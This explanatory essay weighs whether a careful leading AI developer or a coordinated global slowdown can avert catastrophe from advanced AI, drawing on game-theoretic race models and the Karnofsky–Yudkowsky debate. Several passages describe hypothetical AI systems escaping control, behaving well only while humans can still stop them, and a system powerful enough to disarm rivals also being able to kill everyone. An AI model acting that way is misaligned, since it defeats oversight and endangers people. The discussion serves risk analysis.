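# Global restraint or a careful leader: what a good outcome from advanced AI requires

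## What the dispute is about

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are training increasingly capable AI models. Some researchers, including people who work at these companies, fear that a future model could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. They mostly agree that safety research could lower the risk but takes time. They disagree about how to get that time. Some think all major developers have to slow down together, under a treaty or a law. Others think the most careful developers can manage alone if they stay far enough ahead to pause, work on safety and resume before a rival overtakes them.

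A company that believes its next model may be dangerous, and whose nearest rival is six months behind, has several options. It can train the model anyway. It can spend up to six months on safety work and then train the model, giving up some or all of its lead. It can wait for as long as the safety work takes and let the rival pass. Or it can seek an agreement that neither company will train such a model until both know how to do it safely.

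Anthropic faced a mild version of this choice in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company first wanted better security and better alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. It moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, monitoring and safeguards, continued smaller research projects, and left open a longer delay if progress by January was disappointing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay by Amodei, reports that he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading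 American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the same essay, he asked Congress to set a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The delay fits the case for a careful leader, while the law he sought is closer to global restraint, though the two positions can be compatible.

The assumption throughout is that losing control of advanced AI is a real risk, which many people reject. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in his own name, makes the same assumption in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He sets aside objections that amount to calling the risk silly, and suggests that people who hold them ask what they would want if they changed their minds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes more bluntly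 in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that anyone who does not expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, any time soon should oppose costly slowdowns and say so plainly.

### Lead and restraint

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, an earlier essay in the series, Carlsmith defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range as the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. Developers need to keep the frontier within the range. Safety research extends the range, and risk evaluation finds its limit. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back, or steer it elsewhere, when the frontier is too close to that limit. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts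 the slime safely and a weak flashlight to find it with, but they also need the patience to stand still while the slime melts.

A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leading developer's current capability. Measuring it in time rather than test scores makes it directly comparable with the time the leader wants for safety work.

Carlsmith then sorts restraint by how many parties it takes. Individual restraint needs no agreement between developers and comes in two forms. In burning a lead, a developer slows down to work on safety, for no longer than its lead lasts. In dropping out of the race, it slows or stops even though it will fall behind. Carlsmith gives several reasons a developer might drop out: it may think the risk of continuing is too high, refuse to be the one who destroys humanity even if somebody else will, hope to make the race less intense, or want to follow the policy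 it wishes everyone in its position would follow. A developer that drops out can still publish safety research for those who stay in.

Whether a pause only uses up a company's lead or puts it behind its rivals depends on how long the pause lasts. A company with a six-month lead that pauses for nine months uses up its lead in the first six and falls behind in the last three, whatever it called the pause at the start. Since no company knows exactly how far back its rivals are, it may fall behind without noticing.

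Collective restraint means that several developers or states slow down together, by agreement or under rules. A national law could require a company to convince a neutral third party that its next model is safe before training it, much as aviation and nuclear regulators require proof of safety today. States could sign treaties or set up inspection bodies modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, or, more crudely, one power could force restraint on another. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national law than about international restraint, which he finds much harder because no international body plays the role that a government plays at home. He also doubts that the world should want such a body.

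A single cautious company can restrain itself without waiting for others to agree. Individual restraint also creates less danger of concentrated power, since nobody has to build an authority that can stop everyone else. But it does not bind other developers. A leading developer that slows down gains only as much time as its lead, which may be very little if everyone is racing, including some who want a lead so they can slow down later. If a developer drops out, the danger from those still racing remains.

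### Whose lead over whom

People use "the lead" for at least three different gaps, often without distinguishing them, and the gaps differ in who can use them up.

One is the gap between companies, say between Anthropic and Google. A chief executive can decide to spend it without asking anyone.

Another lead is the one American developers hold over Chinese developers. In late 2026 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put it at about six to seven months, and Amodei put it at rarely more than six to twelve. No single company can use this lead for safety. If Anthropic stops and OpenAI carries on, Anthropic loses its own position but the American lead over China stays the same. All the leading American companies would have to slow down together, which takes a law or an agreement among them. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that Amodei wants what he calls pacing,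 or slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without halting development, and accepts that the lead over China limits how far companies in democratic countries can go. He had once hoped for a longer lead. In an early 2025 interview covered in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he proposed keeping a two-year lead over China through export controls and using part of it for safeguards.

The remaining gap is between closed and open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers of closed models keep them private, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. When an open-weight model catches up, anyone with the right hardware can run it and nobody can recall the copies, whereas a rival company catching up adds only one developer to worry about. A company's decision or a deal between Washington and Beijing does not address this unless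 it also covers publishing weights. Theft has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because a spy who copies the weights immediately ends the developer's lead over the spy's employer. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters for this reason.

### When a lead is enough

For a careful leader to prevent the catastrophe without a general slowdown, three things have to be true:

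1. The lead lasts longer than the safety work takes at the stage when models become dangerous.
2. The leader spends the lead on safety.
3. When the lead ends, less careful developers can no longer cause the catastrophe, or they have agreed to restraint.

The lead that matters is the one the leader holds when models become dangerous. A year's lead in harmless models helps little if rivals close the gap before then. Time near that stage is also more useful to researchers, who can then study systems that resemble the ones they fear. Recursive self-improvement would complicate the calculation. Six months could then span several generations of models, so the same lead in time would mean a far larger gap in ability, but the safety work would have to cover all those generations. The leader will probably also need to pause for safety work more than once. Carlsmith thinks it misleading to imagine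 a single pause after which the problem stays solved; he expects a need for restraint at each new level of capability. If three successive generations each need four months of safety work, the leader needs a twelve-month lead in all, unless it pulls ahead again in between. The lead may last longer if a follower learns from the leader's models, because the follower could slow down when the leader does, and a month of waiting would then use up less than a month of lead.

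A leader that has the time may not use it well. It has to notice that it has reached the dangerous stage, which takes risk evaluation, and then resist using its lead for products and market share. It may have to give up a lot. Carlsmith puts great weight on AI systems that do alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow. That research needs a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which a company could otherwise sell or use to train its next model.

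The condition about what happens when the lead ends is easy to overlook, because the careful leader seems to have succeeded once its model is safe. Suppose the safety work takes five months and the lead is eight. Three months after the leader succeeds, a rival reaches the same capability with its own safety range, which may be narrower. Carlsmith points out that in any world with several developers, one can be cautious enough and good enough at judging risk while another is not. The leader's success helps only if it has changed the rival's situation by then. The leader might share its safety methods, if the rival will adopt them, or use its own systems to strengthen the world's defences until a misbehaving model can do only limited damage. It might also persuade or force the rival to hold back, which would turn the careful leader strategy into a form of collective restraint.

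### When a joint slowdown is enough

Collective restraint also works only if enough of the relevant developers join, someone can check that they comply, and they use the time it gives them.

The longer a slowdown lasts, the smaller the projects it has to cover. At present, frontier training needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, and a few firms such as ASML and TSMC dominate the supply chain, so a small number of governments could cover most of the field. Carlsmith assumes that a coalition would need at least the United States or China, and preferably both as willing members. But algorithms also improve, and he uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that stood still, and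 one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Carlsmith expects a real pause to slow research, which would lengthen those times, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

Inspectors checking compliance can look for data centres, which are large, expensive and use a lot of power, but a secret team working on better algorithms gives them much less to find. Carlsmith recalls that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years under a convention without effective verification. He also worries that the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic work would be frightening in itself. An international body deciding whether development can resume may have to see how a new model works to judge whether it is safe, and a government will expect its rivals to learn whatever it shows that body. This gives the leading country a reason to stay out of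 an agreement, or to accept a halt with no procedure for ending it.

How much time the world needs depends on what the time is for, and the two camps often have different amounts in mind. Carlsmith wants to use it mainly for alignment research done largely by AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think humans today are not clever enough to solve the problem and want to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith estimates that most biological methods of doing this would take more than a decade. MIRI's report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out a worldwide halt that lasts until the field has justified confidence that development can resume without catastrophic risk. A good lead might be enough if the work takes a few months. A lead of the size Amodei describes would not be enough for work that takes a few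 years, but Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could probably hold for that long. He doubts that even the coalition would last for decades.

Waiting also does harm, and Carlsmith tries to estimate how much. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He finds that easy to believe for the first few years and harder for later decades. In 2026 Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people now alive, concluded that the delay should last a few years at most. Neither calculation supports a regime that stops AI development and does nothing with the pause, because the benefit depends entirely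 on how fast the risk falls.

### Where the two views meet

Under the careful-leader view, the leader uses up some of its lead by slowing down, which is itself a kind of restraint. The view is therefore not a case for going as fast as possible up to the end. A slowdown can also be collective among companies but unilateral among states, as it would be if American companies together used up some of the US lead over China.

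A lead can also provide time to negotiate. Carlsmith cites two such proposals from 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that, once it is clear America will win, the United States offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety rules. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one, and then draw other countries in with a mixture of military strength and shared benefits. Both plans seek a lead before an agreement, and Carlsmith's main worry about arrangements of this type is that they concentrate power in whoever enforces them. Leaving the bargaining until late also relies on governments still being able to restrain AI by then, and MIRI's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes ways they could lose that ability even if they came to want to use it.

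*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends that the American and Chinese governments agree to a slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and compares it with four alternatives, which Mowshowitz summarises. Plan B is to sabotage Chinese projects to gain a buffer, Plan C is called "Burn the Lead", Plan D is a plain race, and Plan S shuts everything down. The group has sympathy for a shutdown but expects that an agreement to shut down would not stay stable. Plans A, B and C all make time for safety work before superintelligence. Plan A does so with China's consent, Plan B by damaging Chinese projects, and Plan C by using the existing lead.

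Even a treaty would probably leave some state or hidden project outside it, and the members' lead over these outsiders would shrink for as long as the slowdown lasted. Carlsmith allows for this when he says that a coalition might have to change its safety standards if unapproved projects are catching up. The coalition would then be in the position of the company with a rival six months behind, though with more members and, if the treaty works, a longer lead.

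## A model of a race in which caution costs speed

How much safety work a leading developer can do and still stay ahead depends partly on how careful its rival is, and the rival's care depends in turn on the leader's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on each other, to model a race to build the first very powerful AI. The model is simple enough to work through by hand.

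### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability, c, which determines how quickly it could build the AI if it took no precautions. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Going from no precautions to complete safety therefore lowers a team's score by one point.

After that, only the winner's safety level, s, matters. The AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − s.

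A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The lead, written Δ, is the leader's capability minus the runner-up's. It has the same units as safety, so a lead of 0.3 is three tenths of what a team gives up for complete safety. The model doesn't measure the lead in months, but if complete safety took ten months of work, a lead of 0.3 would be three months.

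### How safe the leader can afford to be

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the leader and the runner-up matter, because a leader that can stay ahead of the runner-up can stay ahead of everyone else.

The leader wins as long as its safety level exceeds the runner-up's by no more than Δ. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then win an AI that works with probability s − Δ, which is also what winning is worth to it. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up values that at (1 − e)s. So it cuts corners to win only when

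s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it, but if it goes any higher, it loses the race. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's level is Δ/e when the lead is smaller than the enmity, and 1 otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. At enmity 0.5, it chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The runner-up could then win only with a safety level below 0.3, which is worth less than 0.3 to it. Losing is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety level to win. If the leader had chosen 0.8, the runner-up could have won with a safety level just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.4 it gets from losing. At enmity 0.3 or lower,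 the leader can choose complete safety.

In the ten-month version, the leader facing a bitter enemy does three months of safety work, the full length of its lead. With the same lead, the leader at enmity 0.5 does six months of work, because its rival also holds back for three months. So the condition that the lead must outlast the safety work holds strictly only between bitter enemies. Milder rivals give each other extra time by holding back, even without an agreement.

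The formula describes a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues imagine the teams reaching it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other until neither wants to go further. When enmity is below 1, there are also worse equilibria. If the runner-up had already dropped all its precautions, the leader's best choice would be a precaution level of only 0.3, whatever the enmity, and neither team could then gain by changing its choice alone. The 40% figure is therefore the best the two teams can do without an agreement.

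### More teams and more information

To see how the number of teams affects the risk, the paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and averages the risk over all the draws. Raising μ makes skill count for more relative to corner-cutting, and this always lowers the risk. The paper compares cases where teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, including their own. It considers the last case close to the position of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

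With μ = 2 and enmity 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all three rows, mainly because the runner-up is likely to be closer. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot. Then only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At enmity 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

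Surprisingly, information usually makes things worse too. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner is reckless whenever the race is close. When each team knows only its own, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which is less likely. The ranking of these two cases can reverse when enmity is low, but the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Companies now publish test results for each new model, so they are much closer to knowing everyone's capability than developers were in 2013.

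No one can do much about μ, which depends on the technology, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) calculate the effect of a promise to share the winnings. If every company pledges half of any enormous AI profits to good causes, and regards money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. It also has to be enforced against a winner that may be powerful enough to ignore the courts, a difficulty the paper acknowledges.

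### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose how carefully to race, but not whether to race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) asks whether a player should build at all. She starts with an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs 1 and a player with more weapons than its opponent takes 10 from it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither built.

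She then changes what building does. In what she calls the suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, and builders still pay their costs. In a third game there is a 50% chance of that outcome and a 50% chance of the ordinary arms race. These are the payoffs to one player:

| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player only | 9 | −11 | −1 |
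| The other player only | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the last column, each player does better to build if the other builds (−6 beats −10) and to hold back if the other holds back (0 beats −1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will. The danger is mistrust, because a hunter who expects to be abandoned goes after a hare.

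The game the players are in depends on the chance of doom. With Grace's payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when that chance is below 45% and a stag hunt when it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, each player does best by not building, whatever the others do. She stresses that the numbers are made up.

Carlsmith, drawing on Grace's discussion, gives an example in which two countries could race to build superintelligence. If a country builds it first, the risk of extinction is 50%, and if the country survives, it leads the resulting global order. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60% and the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the resulting order falls somewhere between those two. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too, since building first means a lower risk and a better order. But if the rival will wait, rushing adds 40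 percentage points of extinction risk in exchange for a somewhat better order.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much the country values each order, which Carlsmith leaves open. Suppose it values an order it leads at 1, one its rival leads at 0.5, the one in between at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both wait, the country expects 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and if it rushes alone it expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it prefers to wait when the rival waits. If only the rival rushes, the country expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both rush and each is equally likely to get there first, it expects 0.35, so it prefers to rush when the rival rushes. If the rival reasons the same way, both waiting and both rushing are stable, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma only both rushing would be.

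The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the rival's victory is bad enough. If the in-between order is still worth the average of the other two, this happens once a world led by the rival is worth less than about 0.11, an enmity of about 0.89 in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. It also happens if waiting reduces the risk too little. At the original values, rushing alone is the better choice unless a joint slowdown brings the risk below a third. People who disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma may be disagreeing about how bad Chinese or American dominance would be, or about how much safety research would achieve in the extra time.

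Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which two rushed projects are more dangerous than one because their alignment efforts could fail separately. Slowing down can then be the better choice even against a rival that rushes. With the values above, this requires the extinction risk when both rush to be more than about 73%.

Other models with different set-ups lead to less hopeful conclusions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to be first in which a catastrophe hurts every player alike. The catastrophe then cancels out of each player's decision about when to move, so it does not deter racing, however bad it is. This is close to Carlsmith's case of a rival that will certainly rush. The argument is much weaker when both sides might hold back, because the alternative to causing a catastrophe may then be no catastrophe at all.

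In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), Roussel and colleagues give states only two options, a complete pause or a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They weigh the advantage of winning against the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, and that harm can exceed the value of a safe win. In their model, a moratorium is in a state's own interest under some conditions. Their summary, *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

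### How much trust a slowdown needs

In a stag hunt, a country should wait only if it is confident enough that its rival will wait too. With the values used above for Carlsmith's example, it needs to think the chance of that is at least 46%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, put the required trust much lower. They call the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and give mutual restraint a payoff of 10 and a mutual race a payoff of 1. If one state races while the other holds back, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table reverses these last two payoffs, which doesn't fit the game their text describes.) With the payoffs given here, restraint is the better choice once there is more than an 11% chance that the other side is also holding back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can be far from perfect and still work.

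The low threshold comes from the wide gap between 10 and 1, which they defend by examining why states would race. The usual reason is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Capabilities would also have to improve very fast, which is when control is hardest. Even a successful project would give a few people power over their own country that no court or parliament could check. So a state that accepts this reason for racing should expect a race to go badly.

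Katzke and Futerman also think that states could verify restraint on superintelligence more easily than most arms control. States resist inspections that would reveal other secrets, and inspectors have trouble when military and civilian uses look alike. Ordinary AI has both problems. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous, distinctive data centres that satellites can see, and that no economy would depend on it yet. They concede in a footnote that verification could become harder if developers learn to spread training across many sites or need much less compute.

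Trust can also fail before anyone builds an inspection system. Carlsmith points out that assuming the other side will defect can make it defect. If each government announces that its rival will obviously race, both have a reason to race, even if they would have preferred to wait.

### Adding luck to the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. It keeps the trade-off between safety and speed, but a higher score only raises a team's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. At decisiveness 0, the race is a coin toss. At 1, a team whose score is 0.3 higher wins about 57% of the time, and at 10 it wins about 95% of the time.

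When the model includes luck and each state knows the other's capability, there is exactly one equilibrium, instead of several, for any decisiveness above zero. As luck disappears, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, the value given by the earlier formula.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to help a competitor win. The paper gives the race for the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. Once the path to a bomb became clear, the United States spent heavily to move faster and went ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. The paper acknowledges that decisiveness is hard to measure, so this example illustrates its result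 without testing it. If AI research becomes more predictable as it approaches dangerous capabilities, the model implies that companies will be most tempted to cut corners when doing so is most dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the earlier warning about information. Knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when the race is very decisive, but safer when it is less decisive. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, the effect reverses at a decisiveness of about 6. Information helps when a laggard learns that it is too far behind to bother racing. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest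 that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shown what it had.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. States test dangerous technology on the way to mastering it, so the loser's carelessness can hurt everyone too. The more the loser's choices affect the risk, the less each state gains from its own caution, and the less careful they all become. A careful leader does worse than in the original model, because its precautions protect it from only some of the accidents.

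On the other hand, safety work can also help competitors. In a spreadsheet model by Grace, a fraction of each player's safety work makes the other player's AI safer. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into speed, and a player that puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. Full safety is still the best choice, because it gets the opponent halfway to a safe AI, which is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace makes only modest claims for the model, and a different fraction could reverse the result. But the model gives a company that drops out of the race a reason to keep publishing safety research.

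*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to put realistic numbers on a race between three labs. In its model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the labs race and 5.8% if they follow a common rule. The 75% is an input, taken from the AI Futures Project's estimate for development at full speed. If the input is 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The comparison favours a joint slowdown in both cases, but the size of the benefit depends mostly on the assumed risk of racing, which cannot be checked within the model.

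### What the models leave out

The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model ends when the first team builds its AI, which they assume will be so powerful that nothing the others build later matters. If it isn't, the leader's success only postpones the problem. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and enmity 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the runner-up's is 0.3. If the runner-up went on to build its own AI at that level, and the two could fail independently, the chance that neither failed would be 18%. The runner-up might take more care once the race was over, and the leader might be able to stop it or help it. The model includes neither possibility, and the condition about what happens when the lead ends concerns both.

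*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, addresses part of the gap. In their model, a state that is behind waits to use a dangerous technology until it catches up with the leader, provided that it is fairly weak or hostility is only moderate. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result of Stafford's, that a larger lead lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Under the formula Δ/e, a longer lead never makes things worse, but in reality it might if the laggard is desperate.

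The models also treat the lead as fixed while the leader uses it for safety work, but a rival can copy the leader's methods or steal its weights. If the lead in the example shrank from 0.3 to 0.1 during that work, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.2 at enmity 0.5, and it might not find out in time. Emery-Xu and colleagues list spying among the things a later model should include.

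The omission that causes the most difficulty for both sides of the dispute is the player who does not believe in the risk. Carlsmith, following Holden Karnofsky, notes that such a player rushes whatever others do and does not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down, so it is playing neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a runner-up that thinks disaster impossible has no reason to take precautions, so it sets its safety level at 0. The leader can then stay ahead only if its own safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% even if the two teams bear each other no ill will, the same as if they were bitter enemies.

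Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10%. That estimate is well inside the range where her game is an arms race, so building is the better choice whatever the other player does. But in her payoffs, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If it were five times as bad, the arms race would become a stag hunt at a 15% chance of extinction instead of 45%, and someone whose estimate was only a little higher than the median researcher's would want to wait if others did.

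## Two arguments of 2022 for and against relying on a careful leader

Some developers see no danger and will race whatever the others do. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky both started from this problem but disagreed about what careful developers could achieve. Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought careful developers might protect everyone if they stayed ahead and used the time well. Yudkowsky thought a safe leader would achieve almost nothing unless it could also stop everyone else.

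### Racing through a minefield

Karnofsky compares developing advanced AI to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the runners. A runner who hurries may step on a mine, but one who slows down too much lets a less careful runner go ahead and step on it instead. The dangers are also hard to detect, because training that punishes bad behaviour may only teach an AI system to behave well while humans can still stop it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who learns what his daughters are really like only after he has given them power over him.

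He divides companies and governments into cautious and incautious ones. Together, the cautious ones need to be able to contain the others at all times, either by stopping them from releasing a dangerous system or by stopping that system from causing a catastrophe. He therefore doesn't want cautious developers to drop out, since the incautious ones would probably end up with the strongest AI. He wants the cautious ones to lead as a group. If one cautious company overtakes another, the group can contain the incautious ones as well as before.

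Parts of Karnofsky's plan need a lead over rivals. Alignment research takes time, and he suggests building systems without ambitious aims, using AI systems to check each other, and learning to interpret their inner workings. Once a system is safe, he wants its developer to release it quickly, so that it can find and patch security holes before a dangerous system exploits them. A dangerous system would also have more trouble making money or gaining allies if it had to compete with safe ones. This works only while the defenders' systems are about as capable as the attackers'. The leader therefore has to guard its weights against theft and be cautious about publicizing impressive results, which could make rivals race harder or show them what to aim for.

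Other parts depend on what others do. A company can test models for hidden aims, or deliberately train a model to behave dangerously, without being far ahead. But its results and the safety methods it publishes protect nobody unless rivals or governments act on them. Companies that would both prefer to go slowly could strike a deal or even merge, if they could do so without breaking antitrust law. Karnofsky also hopes that tests for dangerous AI could become company pledges, then something that investors and employees expect of new companies, and eventually law and treaties. If a catastrophe seemed close, governments might use sanctions, cyberattacks or even military force against a project that refused to comply, which a company could support only with evidence and monitoring tools.

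Karnofsky doesn't estimate how long the lead must last, but he considers a favourable case in which a safe system takes about 10% more effort than a dangerous one. On a two-year project, the extra work would take less than three months, so a six-month lead would easily be long enough for the leader to do it. He still finds the situation nerve-wracking, because many developers might try to build such systems and some wouldn't put in the extra 10%. Those developers could cause the catastrophe after the lead ended.

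Karnofsky also worries that a leader might not spend its lead on safety. Making a product safe enough to sell takes much less work than ruling out a catastrophe, and different work, so customers won't force a company to do the rest. Shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable model. He wants companies to prepare in advance by setting up boards that can make such a decision.

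The least certain part of the plan is how much safe AI can do against dangerous AI. Patching software would do little against a pathogen designed by a careless developer's model. If attack is easier than defence, the careful group has to rely on monitoring and force, and it needs governments for both.

### A time limit that a safe leader does not lift

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too, because chips are widely available and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. In some of his examples, the next developer needs only six months.

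Suppose the leader's own AI is perfectly safe, and each of the next five developers' AIs has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 41%, or 97% if each has a 50% chance. Yudkowsky thinks the odds are worse than in either case, and weaker developers would keep arriving after the first five.

He applies the same reasoning to collective restraint. If all the powerful developers hold back, smaller ones will still build advanced AI as chips and algorithms improve. In his view, a joint slowdown only postpones the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stop almost completely everywhere. He is therefore nearly as sceptical of a partial agreement as he is of relying on a careful leader.

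Yudkowsky argues that a developer can't prevent catastrophe by building only weak, harmless systems. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one doesn't stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He chose that laboratory, part of the company now called Meta, because its leaders openly disdained talk of AGI safety. It also wouldn't be enough for a leader to discover the danger in time. If DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that its model was planning to kill everyone and refused to run it, he expects Facebook would run one of its own two years later.

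So the leader has to use its AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act, though the current version on MIRI's site has "pivotal use". His example is an AI that builds microscopic machines to destroy all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this. He chose an example he could disown because he thinks all the real candidates are politically unacceptable. The example also slightly overstates how powerful the AI would have to be.

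He then argues that no pivotal act is safe, because any AI able to stop every other project could also kill everyone. Human supervisors couldn't solve this by checking the AI's plan first, because they need the AI for the things they can't work out themselves. The leader would therefore have to align an extremely capable system before its lead ended and on the first attempt, since nobody would survive a failure.

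So the work needed before the lead ends depends on what the leader must do for everyone else afterwards. A company can probably let an AI look for software bugs while it still doubts the AI's motives, but it would need far more confidence to let an AI disarm every other laboratory. If Yudkowsky is right that only disarming them would work, a lead long enough for Karnofsky's defensive measures could be much too short to gain that confidence.

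### Objections to a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak and safe pivotal act exists. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he concludes that no single institution should attempt a pivotal act. Such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out, because a company that intends to destroy its rivals' hardware gives them a reason to fear it and to try to build advanced AI first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this raises enmity, which makes it harder for the leader to be cautious.

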